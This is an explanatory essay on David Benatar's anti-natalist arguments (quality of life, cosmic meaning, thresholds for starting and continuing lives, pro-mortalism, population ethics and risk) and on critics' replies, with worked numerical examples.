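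DeGrazia calls this a powerful argument, and agrees that a thing isn't good for us just because most people think it is. But he says any list must be made from some perspective, and the right one takes account of what sort of creature we are. Human beings are social, pursue goals and appreciate beauty, so friendship, accomplishment and aesthetic enrichment are good for us. He doubts a standard that ignored our nature would be suitable for judging our lives, even if we could understand it.

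Human nature also includes laziness and cruelty, and DeGrazia admits that he has no developed account of which parts of it matter. He suspects that they are the parts that promote harmonious social living, or at least do not undermine it. A bigger difficulty is that our nature may determine which things are good for us but not how much of them we need, and Benatar's complaint is mainly about how much we get. Our nature explains why a human life needs friendship and understanding, but not why eighty years of friendship, or the understanding of a clever human being, should be enough.

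### Why Benatar does not subtract the bad from the good

Someone might accept much of what Benatar says about discomfort and frustration, and simply add up the good in a life and take away the bad. Benatar thinks this is too crude. The order of good and bad matters, for example, since a life that begins well and then becomes steadily worse seems worse than one with the same total more evenly spread. So does the sheer amount of bad. He compares two lives, which we can call the calm life and the stormy life:

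| | Good | Bad | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm life** | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| **Stormy life** | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The stormy life has the larger surplus of good over bad, but Benatar thinks we could reasonably judge it worse because it contains so much bad. He holds that once the bad in a life passes some threshold, no amount of good can make up for it.

The example is persuasive, but we can accept it without thinking that the calm life is bad. Suppose that a unit of bad counts *k* times as much as a unit of good. The calm life is then worth 15 − 5*k* and the stormy life 70 − 50*k*. The calm life is better once *k* is more than about 1.22, but it stays above zero until *k* reaches 3. If *k* is 1.5, for example, the calm life scores 7.5 and the stormy one −5. A threshold has a similar effect, since 50 units of bad may cross it when 5 do not. To show that every life is bad, Benatar must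 show that every life contains enough bad to cross the threshold, or that bad counts for far more than good.

### Is pain stronger than pleasure?

In *The Human Predicament*, Benatar tries to show that good and bad are unequal in ways that affect everyone. Landau sets out the main differences:

- **Duration.** Intense pleasures, such as orgasms, are short, while intense pains, such as backaches, can last. There is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure.
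- **Intensity.** The worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good. We would not accept an hour of the worst pain to get an hour of the greatest pleasure.
- **Ease of onset.** An injury can happen in an instant, but healing takes much longer, and some harms, such as many cases of cancer or dementia, never heal.

Benatar concludes that there is "much more bad than good even for the luckiest of humans". Landau grants the differences between pain and pleasure but says that this conclusion doesn't follow from them. He imagines Anna, whose life has many powerful pleasures and only a few weak, brief pains. She too would refuse to trade an hour of the worst pain for an hour of the greatest pleasure, but her refusal doesn't show how much of either she has had. At most, Landau says, a life like hers has more potential bad than potential good. If an hour of pain counted for five times as much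 as an hour of pleasure, a life with ten pleasant hours for every painful one would still be pleasant on balance.

Landau also says that good lifers have a good physical and emotional background feeling by default. This works as a reply to the claim about chronic pleasure, because quiet contentment can last for years even though ecstasy cannot. Landau does not offer it as a reply himself.

Anna is an invented case, and few people go through life with only weak and brief pains. Landau accepts that good lifers are sometimes ill, lonely or depressed, and more often in old age. Benatar describes much worse things, including severe burns, quadriplegia, cancer and depression, and notes that we decline in many ways after our early twenties. Landau answers that some people recover from terrible experiences and go on to have good lives, and that a slow decline can leave a life good overall. Benatar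 could still argue that old age and dying outweigh the good decades before them, even for the luckiest people. But that claim depends on how much suffering particular lives contain, so general differences between pain and pleasure can't establish it.

### Must a good life be close to perfect?

Much therefore depends on Benatar's standard. He compares human lives with the best life we can imagine, one that lasts much longer than ninety years and has no pain, anxiety, frustration or boredom.

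Trisel objects that a standard for judging lives must respect the laws of nature. He invents three standards that ignore them. Under the Extreme Standard, a life is good only if it has no pain or negative mental states, each desire is fulfilled within 15 minutes, and it lasts at least 240 years. The Super Extreme Standard cuts the time limit to one minute and raises the minimum lifespan to 50,000 years, and the Perfection Standard requires instant fulfilment and eternal life. Trisel thinks that once we ignore what is physically possible, choosing between the three is arbitrary. Benatar replies that choosing perfection is not arbitrary, because it is the highest standard there could be. This explains why perfection is a natural top for the scale, but it doesn't explain why a life that falls short of perfection should be bad.

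Trisel also argues that if Benatar judges existing lives by perfection, he cannot consistently set a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one. Benatar replies that a teacher may mark an essay out of 100 per cent, but set one threshold for a pass and another for a first-class result. In the same way, we might measure all lives against perfection and say that only perfect lives are worth starting, while imperfect ones are worth continuing.

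The analogy removes the inconsistency but weakens the argument. An essay marked at 75 per cent is imperfect and may still be very good, so we cannot tell from the scale alone how high a life must score to be good. Benatar needs a separate reason to set the threshold for starting a life at 100 per cent. The asymmetry argument would provide one, but the quality-of-life argument is supposed to work without it.

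*Are Lives Worth Creating?* (Metz 2011) questions several of Benatar's premises and inferences. Benatar quotes two of Metz's objections to judging life from the standpoint of the universe. Given how human value judgements evolved, Metz thinks this standpoint is very unlikely to inform them. He also notes that Benatar regularly judges what is harmful or immoral without it. Benatar replies that the standpoint is less remote than Metz takes it to be. People already think that sickness and pain are bad and that intelligence and vigour are good, he says, and the wider perspective only lets us see how far we fall short in the things we value. He replies similarly to Rivka Weinberg, who argues that we have no position outside life from which to assess our preference for it.

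This answers Metz fairly well, but Benatar concludes from it that "our lives are considerably worse than they could be". One can agree with that and still deny that they are bad, because less good is not the same as bad. When Trisel points out that life could easily be worse, Benatar replies that losing both arms is very bad even though losing both legs as well would be worse. By similar reasoning, the possibility of a better life doesn't make a good life bad.

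Landau adds that we can imagine far worse lives, such as eternal torment like that in Dante's *Inferno*, as easily as far better ones. If lives are bad because they could have been better, they could equally be good because they could have been worse. Benatar foresees this objection and replies that even the cleverest people are much closer to knowing nothing than to knowing everything. Landau answers that this does not hold for other goods. He thinks people with good lives are closer to extreme pleasure than to extreme pain, and closer to being loved than to being hated.

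He also rejects judging a life by where it falls between two extremes. Warren Buffett's fortune is much closer to nothing than to all the wealth on earth, but Buffett is not poor. Beyond a certain point, more of a good thing may add little, or even make life worse. This is probably the best answer to Benatar's complaint that our lives contain too little of what is good, though it works better for wealth than for years of healthy life, which many people would like more of.

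Landau's further objection, that the argument proves too much, is less effective. He says it would also imply that the lives of dogs and whales are bad, and even that the existence of mountains is bad. But Benatar says at the start of *Better Never to Have Been* that his argument applies to all sentient beings, and mountains have no experiences or interests that could go badly.

### Does it matter that life has no cosmic meaning?

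Benatar thinks that every life, including Anna's, lacks cosmic meaning. In his view, a life has meaning when it reaches beyond its own limits. Many lives do so on earth, through love, raising children, charity or sharing knowledge, but cosmic meaning would require making a positive difference to the whole universe for ever. He regards the lack of cosmic meaning as serious, and as a reason not to create people.

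Metz (2022) responds to this argument in *Does the lack of cosmic meaning make our lives bad?*, and Lougheed (2023) sets out and criticises his reply in *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism*. Metz grants that no human life has cosmic meaning but doubts that it is so important. He considers contact with aliens, one of the few ways a human life might matter beyond the earth. Most of us would not give up our partners, children or close friends to search for them, which suggests that we value those relationships at least as much. Lougheed answers that some astronauts risk their lives and spend months away from their families, and that the United States spends about 22 billion dollars a year on its space agency while people elsewhere go hungry. This shows that some people value space exploration highly, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to cosmic meaning.

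Metz's other objection is that the further a good was from being possible, the less sense it makes to regret missing it. Someone who ruins a winning lottery ticket in the wash has good reason to be upset. Someone who would have won by buying a ticket at a shop an hour's drive away has less reason, and someone who lives where there has never been a lottery has hardly any. Metz thinks cosmic meaning is like the prize in a lottery that never existed, so its absence gives us no reason to avoid creating people.

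Lougheed replies that death is a counterexample. A world in which people never die is extremely remote from ours, but it is reasonable to regret that we will die. Even if living forever would eventually be boring, he says, we can still regret that we will not live for 100,000 years.

Lougheed's reply is less decisive than it looks. Death takes away people and projects that we already have, often when a few more years were possible, whereas nobody has cosmic meaning to lose. Also, probably few people regret missing 100,000 years of life, since Benatar himself observes that they don't mind missing 240. He would say that they should mind, but Metz's principle is about which regrets are reasonable, so Lougheed needs an example in which the regret is clearly reasonable. Even if he finds one, a person can regret lacking a great good and still have a good life. Benatar accepts that people can find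 meaning on earth, and the lack of cosmic meaning doesn't reduce it.

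## What the argument means for creating future people

Benatar wants his argument to count against having children but not against staying alive, so he needs a much higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one.

### Two thresholds or one?

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar sets different standards for a life worth continuing and a life worth starting, and bases both on people's interests. He argues that someone who exists usually has a strong interest in continuing to exist, which only severe harm can outweigh. Someone who doesn't exist has no interest in coming into existence, so a much smaller harm is a decisive reason not to start their life. On this view, a life without a limb can be well worth continuing but not worth starting.

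Derek Parfit suggested that if doctors benefit someone by saving their life just after it begins, even though they leave the person with a serious impairment, then starting a life with the same impairment might benefit the person too. Benatar replies that there is no moment "just after" a life begins in the sense that matters morally. He thinks a being gradually acquires moral standing, from late in pregnancy, and that its interest in living grows gradually too. Many people would accept the loss of a leg to save an adult's life but not to save an embryo's.

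DeGrazia asks why it should matter whether someone already exists when we ask if their life is worth living. The most promising answer he finds is that most people value their own lives, which makes those lives more valuable. But Benatar can't easily use this answer, because he gives little weight to people's opinions of their own lives.

DeGrazia also explains the missing limb differently. In his view, whether a life is worth living depends on the interests of the person who would live it, while whether to have a child is an ethical question that also depends on other things. Someone can therefore consistently think that a life without a limb is worth starting and that it would be better not to start it.

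*Critical Study* (Harman 2009), a review of Benatar's book, discusses a similar case, in which a woman has a temporary condition. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that causes some suffering and death at around forty. If she waits, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait, even though the first child would probably have a life well worth living. Benatar could cite this as another example of a life that is worth continuing but not worth starting. But the woman can have a healthy child instead, and people may imagine a similar choice when they think about the missing limb. If a couple could only ever have a child with a missing limb, the case against having one would seem much weaker.

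Christopher Belshaw, another anti-natalist, objects that if the bad things in a life are a reason not to start it, then those still to come are also a reason to end it. Benatar answers that Belshaw ignores the interest in continuing to live. This answer works only if that interest outweighs the bad things still to come, and several critics argue that by Benatar's own account it usually doesn't.

### Does the argument imply that death is better?

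These critics say that Benatar is committed to pro-mortalism, the view that ceasing to exist is always or almost always better for a person than living on. This claim about the value of death does not by itself settle what anyone should do. In *Better to Return Whence We Came*, Sullivan-Bissett considers a form of pro-mortalism that would be unaffected if suicide were neither rational nor irrational.

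Harman thinks the asymmetry argument doesn't have this consequence, because the future happiness of someone who already exists matters even if the absence of happiness is no loss for someone who never exists. She thinks the quality-of-life argument does, because Benatar describes lives as awful, not as falling just short of being worth starting. He also doesn't claim that the good parts of a life tend to come late, so she says that if the argument works for whole lives, it should work for most people's remaining years.

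McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett (2012), in *Better No Longer to Be*, compare Benatar with someone who thinks nobody should start smoking and everyone should stop. That person presumably thinks smoking itself is harmful, not just starting. They argue that Benatar must likewise think existing is harmful. They add that people's wish to go on living will often lack a rational basis if optimism misleads them as much as he says.

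Benatar replies that starting a life can be a serious harm because of something terrible near its end, even if the person has good reason to live through the years before it. This is a good answer to the comparison with smoking, but it covers only part of his case, because the hunger, tiredness and frustrated desires he describes occur throughout life, including its best years.

Benatar also says that death is itself a harm, because it usually deprives people of the good things they would have had. The ancient philosopher Epicurus denied this, arguing that death cannot be bad for us because we no longer exist when it comes. McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett think that Benatar must refute Epicurus and has failed to. Benatar replies that he doesn't need to. Few people accept Epicurus's view, and if it were true, killing would not harm its victims, which would be a problem for everyone. Critics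 also couldn't call pro-mortalism absurd if Epicurus were right, since it is alarming only if death is a harm.

Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, grants that death can be bad because it deprives people of good things, but argues that this doesn't help Benatar, because if a person's remaining life would contain more bad than good, death would spare them more than it took away. Benatar allows that thinking well of one's life can improve it. In Leak's example, a future worth −20 becomes worth +10 if a cheerful outlook adds 30. But this can raise a life above zero only if it was already close, and Leak thinks that Benatar's description puts most lives far below zero.

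By 2017 Benatar also held that death is bad partly because it annihilates the person. In principle, this could make living on better even when the years ahead are bad overall. But everyone dies eventually, so annihilation is a reason to live longer only if it is worse when it comes sooner. If the extra years would be bad, Benatar needs to explain why delaying annihilation helps.

The two thresholds fit Benatar's weaker claim better than his stronger one. If lives are much worse than people think, many people may still have more good than bad ahead of them, and death would deprive them of that good. But he also argues, in *The Human Predicament*, that even the luckiest lives contain much more bad than good, which would make it harder to explain why most lives are worth continuing.

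Saul Smilansky calls suicide "a great embarrassment" for Benatar, because so few people die by it. Benatar answers that a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing, that people who overrate their lives will want to go on even when they have reason not to, and that evolution has made people cling to life. These explanations make the rarity of suicide weak evidence that lives are good, but they don't show that lives are bad.

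Smilansky also suggests that having children is a reasonable risk because there is almost always "a way out" of a bad life. Benatar calls this callous. A person in despair faces an agonising choice, and their death would cause terrible grief to the people who love them. He is right that parents cannot use that choice to excuse the risk they impose.

### Why the neutral level matters for populations

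A disagreement about where the neutral level lies matters far more when billions of lives are at stake. For example, suppose three people have lifetime wellbeing of 4, 6 and 8, and each life adds its wellbeing minus the neutral level to the value of the world.

| Neutral level | What each life adds | Total | Lives below neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | +1, +3, +5 | +9 | None |
| **5** | −1, +1, +3 | +3 | One in three |
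| **7** | −3, −1, +1 | −3 | Two in three |

The three lives are the same in every row. With a billion times as many people, the totals in the first and last rows become +9 billion and −3 billion, so adding more people like these makes the world better in the first case and worse in the last. The total turns negative when the neutral level rises above 6, the average of the three lives. Benatar rejects such sums, just as he refuses to subtract the bad in a single life from the good.

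Any estimate of how many people have lives below neutral depends on where the neutral point is set. Diener and Diener, whose survey results seem to show that most people are happy, used a neutral point on the survey scales, which may not be the point at which a life stops being good. They also compared national averages, and a country with a favourable average may contain many people with bad lives.

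On Harman's view of what makes life valuable, far fewer lives would be bad than Benatar claims. She argues that loving relationships and rewarding work may be so valuable that someone who gets cancer when young can still have a very good life. She is unsure whether any pains matter as much, but suggests that knowing one's children are suffering horribly might. Benatar thinks that no actual life is worth starting, though he leaves open how many are not worth continuing. An estimate of the share of bad lives could therefore mean very different things unless "bad" is defined as either not worth starting or not worth continuing.

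### An ideal population of zero

Benatar holds that there should be no people. He thinks even one would have been too many, and cites an estimate that more than 106 billion have lived.

He argues that this answer helps with several puzzles that Parfit raised about population size. If the best world is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small one whose lives are excellent. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging worlds by average wellbeing avoids it but causes other problems. If Adam and Eve lived in bliss, adding a billion people who were almost as happy would make things worse. Whether to have a child today would also depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

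Benatar thinks these puzzles arise because people assume that it is good to add lives worth continuing. If no life is worth starting, the enormous population is worse because it contains more people who have been harmed. He also sees no fault in a theory that implies we should not add a billion people to Adam and Eve's world. He suggests that theories based on totals or averages could be revised to minimize unhappiness instead of maximizing happiness. An empty world would then be ideal, because it contains no unhappiness.

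This is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept his view, since many philosophers would reject a theory *because* it implies that there should be no people. Aiming for the lowest total harm also creates a problem much like Parfit's. It implies that a small population in agony would be better than a large enough one whose members never suffered more than a mild headache. Benatar acknowledges that totals ignore how harm is distributed, but he doesn't settle how to account for its distribution.

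Benatar wants humanity to die out by no longer having children. He rejects killing people to bring this about, since they have an interest in continuing to live. He also defends a legal right to have children, at least for now, by comparing procreation to abortion. If reasonable disagreement about whether abortion is wrongful killing makes it illegitimate to ban abortion, reasonable disagreement about procreation should protect the right to have children too. Harman agrees with this comparison.

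The last generation would still suffer, as there would be nobody younger to grow food, run hospitals or care for the old. Benatar therefore considers a gradual decline, with births continuing for a time at about three quarters of the rate needed to replace the population. He thinks there are two plausible ways to judge this plan:

- **By total harm.** People may have children if doing so reduces the total amount of harm, including the harm to the children.
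- **By rights or duties.** Creating people to make our own lives easier treats them as a mere means. It is either always wrong or permissible only if it prevents much more harm than it causes.

Benatar rejects judging by average harm, because twelve billion bad lives would then be no worse than six billion equally bad ones. Writing in 2006, he thought ordinary parents could not appeal to either test, since the world's problem was a growing population. The question would arise only if the population fell very fast or to a very low level.

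Some people think a world without people would lack something valuable. Benatar replies that nobody would be there to miss it. He suspects that the view reflects human self-importance, and asks whether the world is intrinsically better for having six-legged animals. But someone can value knowledge or love without thinking that an empty world deprives anybody. Benatar adds that such things could not outweigh the suffering in human life, but this claim again depends on his being right about how bad lives are.

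### Risking someone else's life

In his risk argument, Benatar compares having a child to Russian roulette, because parents cannot know whether their child will suffer something terrible. The child has not agreed to the risk. Smilansky points out that people often take large physical and emotional risks, but as Benatar says, choosing a risk for oneself is different from imposing it on someone else.

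Trisel argues that the risk is smaller than Benatar thinks. He notes that 94 per cent of babies are born without a serious birth defect, and says that many children never experience serious harm in their lives. Benatar replies that birth defects are only a few of the thousands of terrible things that can happen. He asks how many people go their whole lives without severe pain, rape, assault, serious disease or disability, or an early death. He cites a World Health Organization estimate that tens of millions of people a year suffer moderate to severe pain without adequate treatment, including 5.5 million with terminal cancer.

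This is a good answer to Trisel, but it doesn't separate two risks. Most people will probably suffer some serious harm, but far fewer may have lives that are bad overall. On the second risk, DeGrazia replies that many people have good lives, so the odds are much better than Benatar suggests, and that prospective parents can often predict with reasonable confidence whether their child will have a good life. He gives no argument that parents can predict this. The claim is plausible for poverty or an inherited disease, but parents can do little to predict a car accident or severe depression twenty years later.

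DeGrazia believes that many decisions to have children, perhaps most, are morally irresponsible because the parents lack the maturity, commitment or resources to be confident that the child will have a good life.

Even a small risk of a terrible life needs some justification. We expose existing children to risks, such as travelling by car, partly because they would miss a great deal if we never did. Benatar can reply that a child who never exists misses nothing, so there is no benefit to weigh against the risk. But this reply relies on the disputed claim from the asymmetry argument that absent pleasures are no worse than present ones. If a child's likely happiness can count in favour of creating the child, as DeGrazia thinks it can, the risk argument shows that parents need good odds, but not that no odds are good enough.

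### Would much better lives be worth starting?

Suppose our descendants cure most diseases, relieve nearly all pain and live much longer. According to the asymmetry argument, starting their lives would still harm them unless nothing bad ever happened to them.

Benatar admits, however, that if lives were largely free of bad, the claim that even a little suffering makes coming into existence a harm would be mainly of theoretical interest. The interests of existing people, such as would-be parents, could more plausibly outweigh so small a harm. Having children might then be permissible, although it would still not benefit the children.

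The quality-of-life argument depends on how much is bad in people's actual lives, so it seems to leave more room for lives to become worth starting if enough of the bad is removed. But Benatar also suggests that only perfect lives may be worth starting. Longer lives would not meet that standard if they still ended in death, which he counts as a serious harm.

Another difficulty is that people's standards may rise as lives improve. Harman finds an argument based on this in Benatar's book. Many people think it wrong to create someone whose life would be much worse than normal, so if lives far better than ours were normal, people would probably think it wrong to create people like us. Benatar concludes that what is normal now sets too low a standard. But the example shows only that "normal" is a poor guide. People with better lives might be wrong to condemn our lives, just as we might be wrong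 to approve of them.

Lougheed (2026), in *Should anti-natalists strive to improve the world?*, argues that anti-natalists can coherently try to improve the world. If many lives are worth continuing, an anti-natalist can reasonably hope for much longer lives, or even immortality, for people who already exist. That gives them reason to support medical research, for example, without giving them reason to have children.

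It is harder to justify creating people now so that others can have better lives later. In the illustration with a neutral level of 7, imagine ten generations of equal size, the first five with lives at 6 and the next five with lives at 9. Counting one person from each generation, the early lives add up to −5 and the later ones to +10, for a total of +5. Someone who accepts such sums could conclude that humanity should continue. But the people with bad lives would not be the ones who had the good lives. Benatar would object that we had used them as a means to other people's happiness, and that if we had stopped having children, nobody would have been deprived of that happiness.
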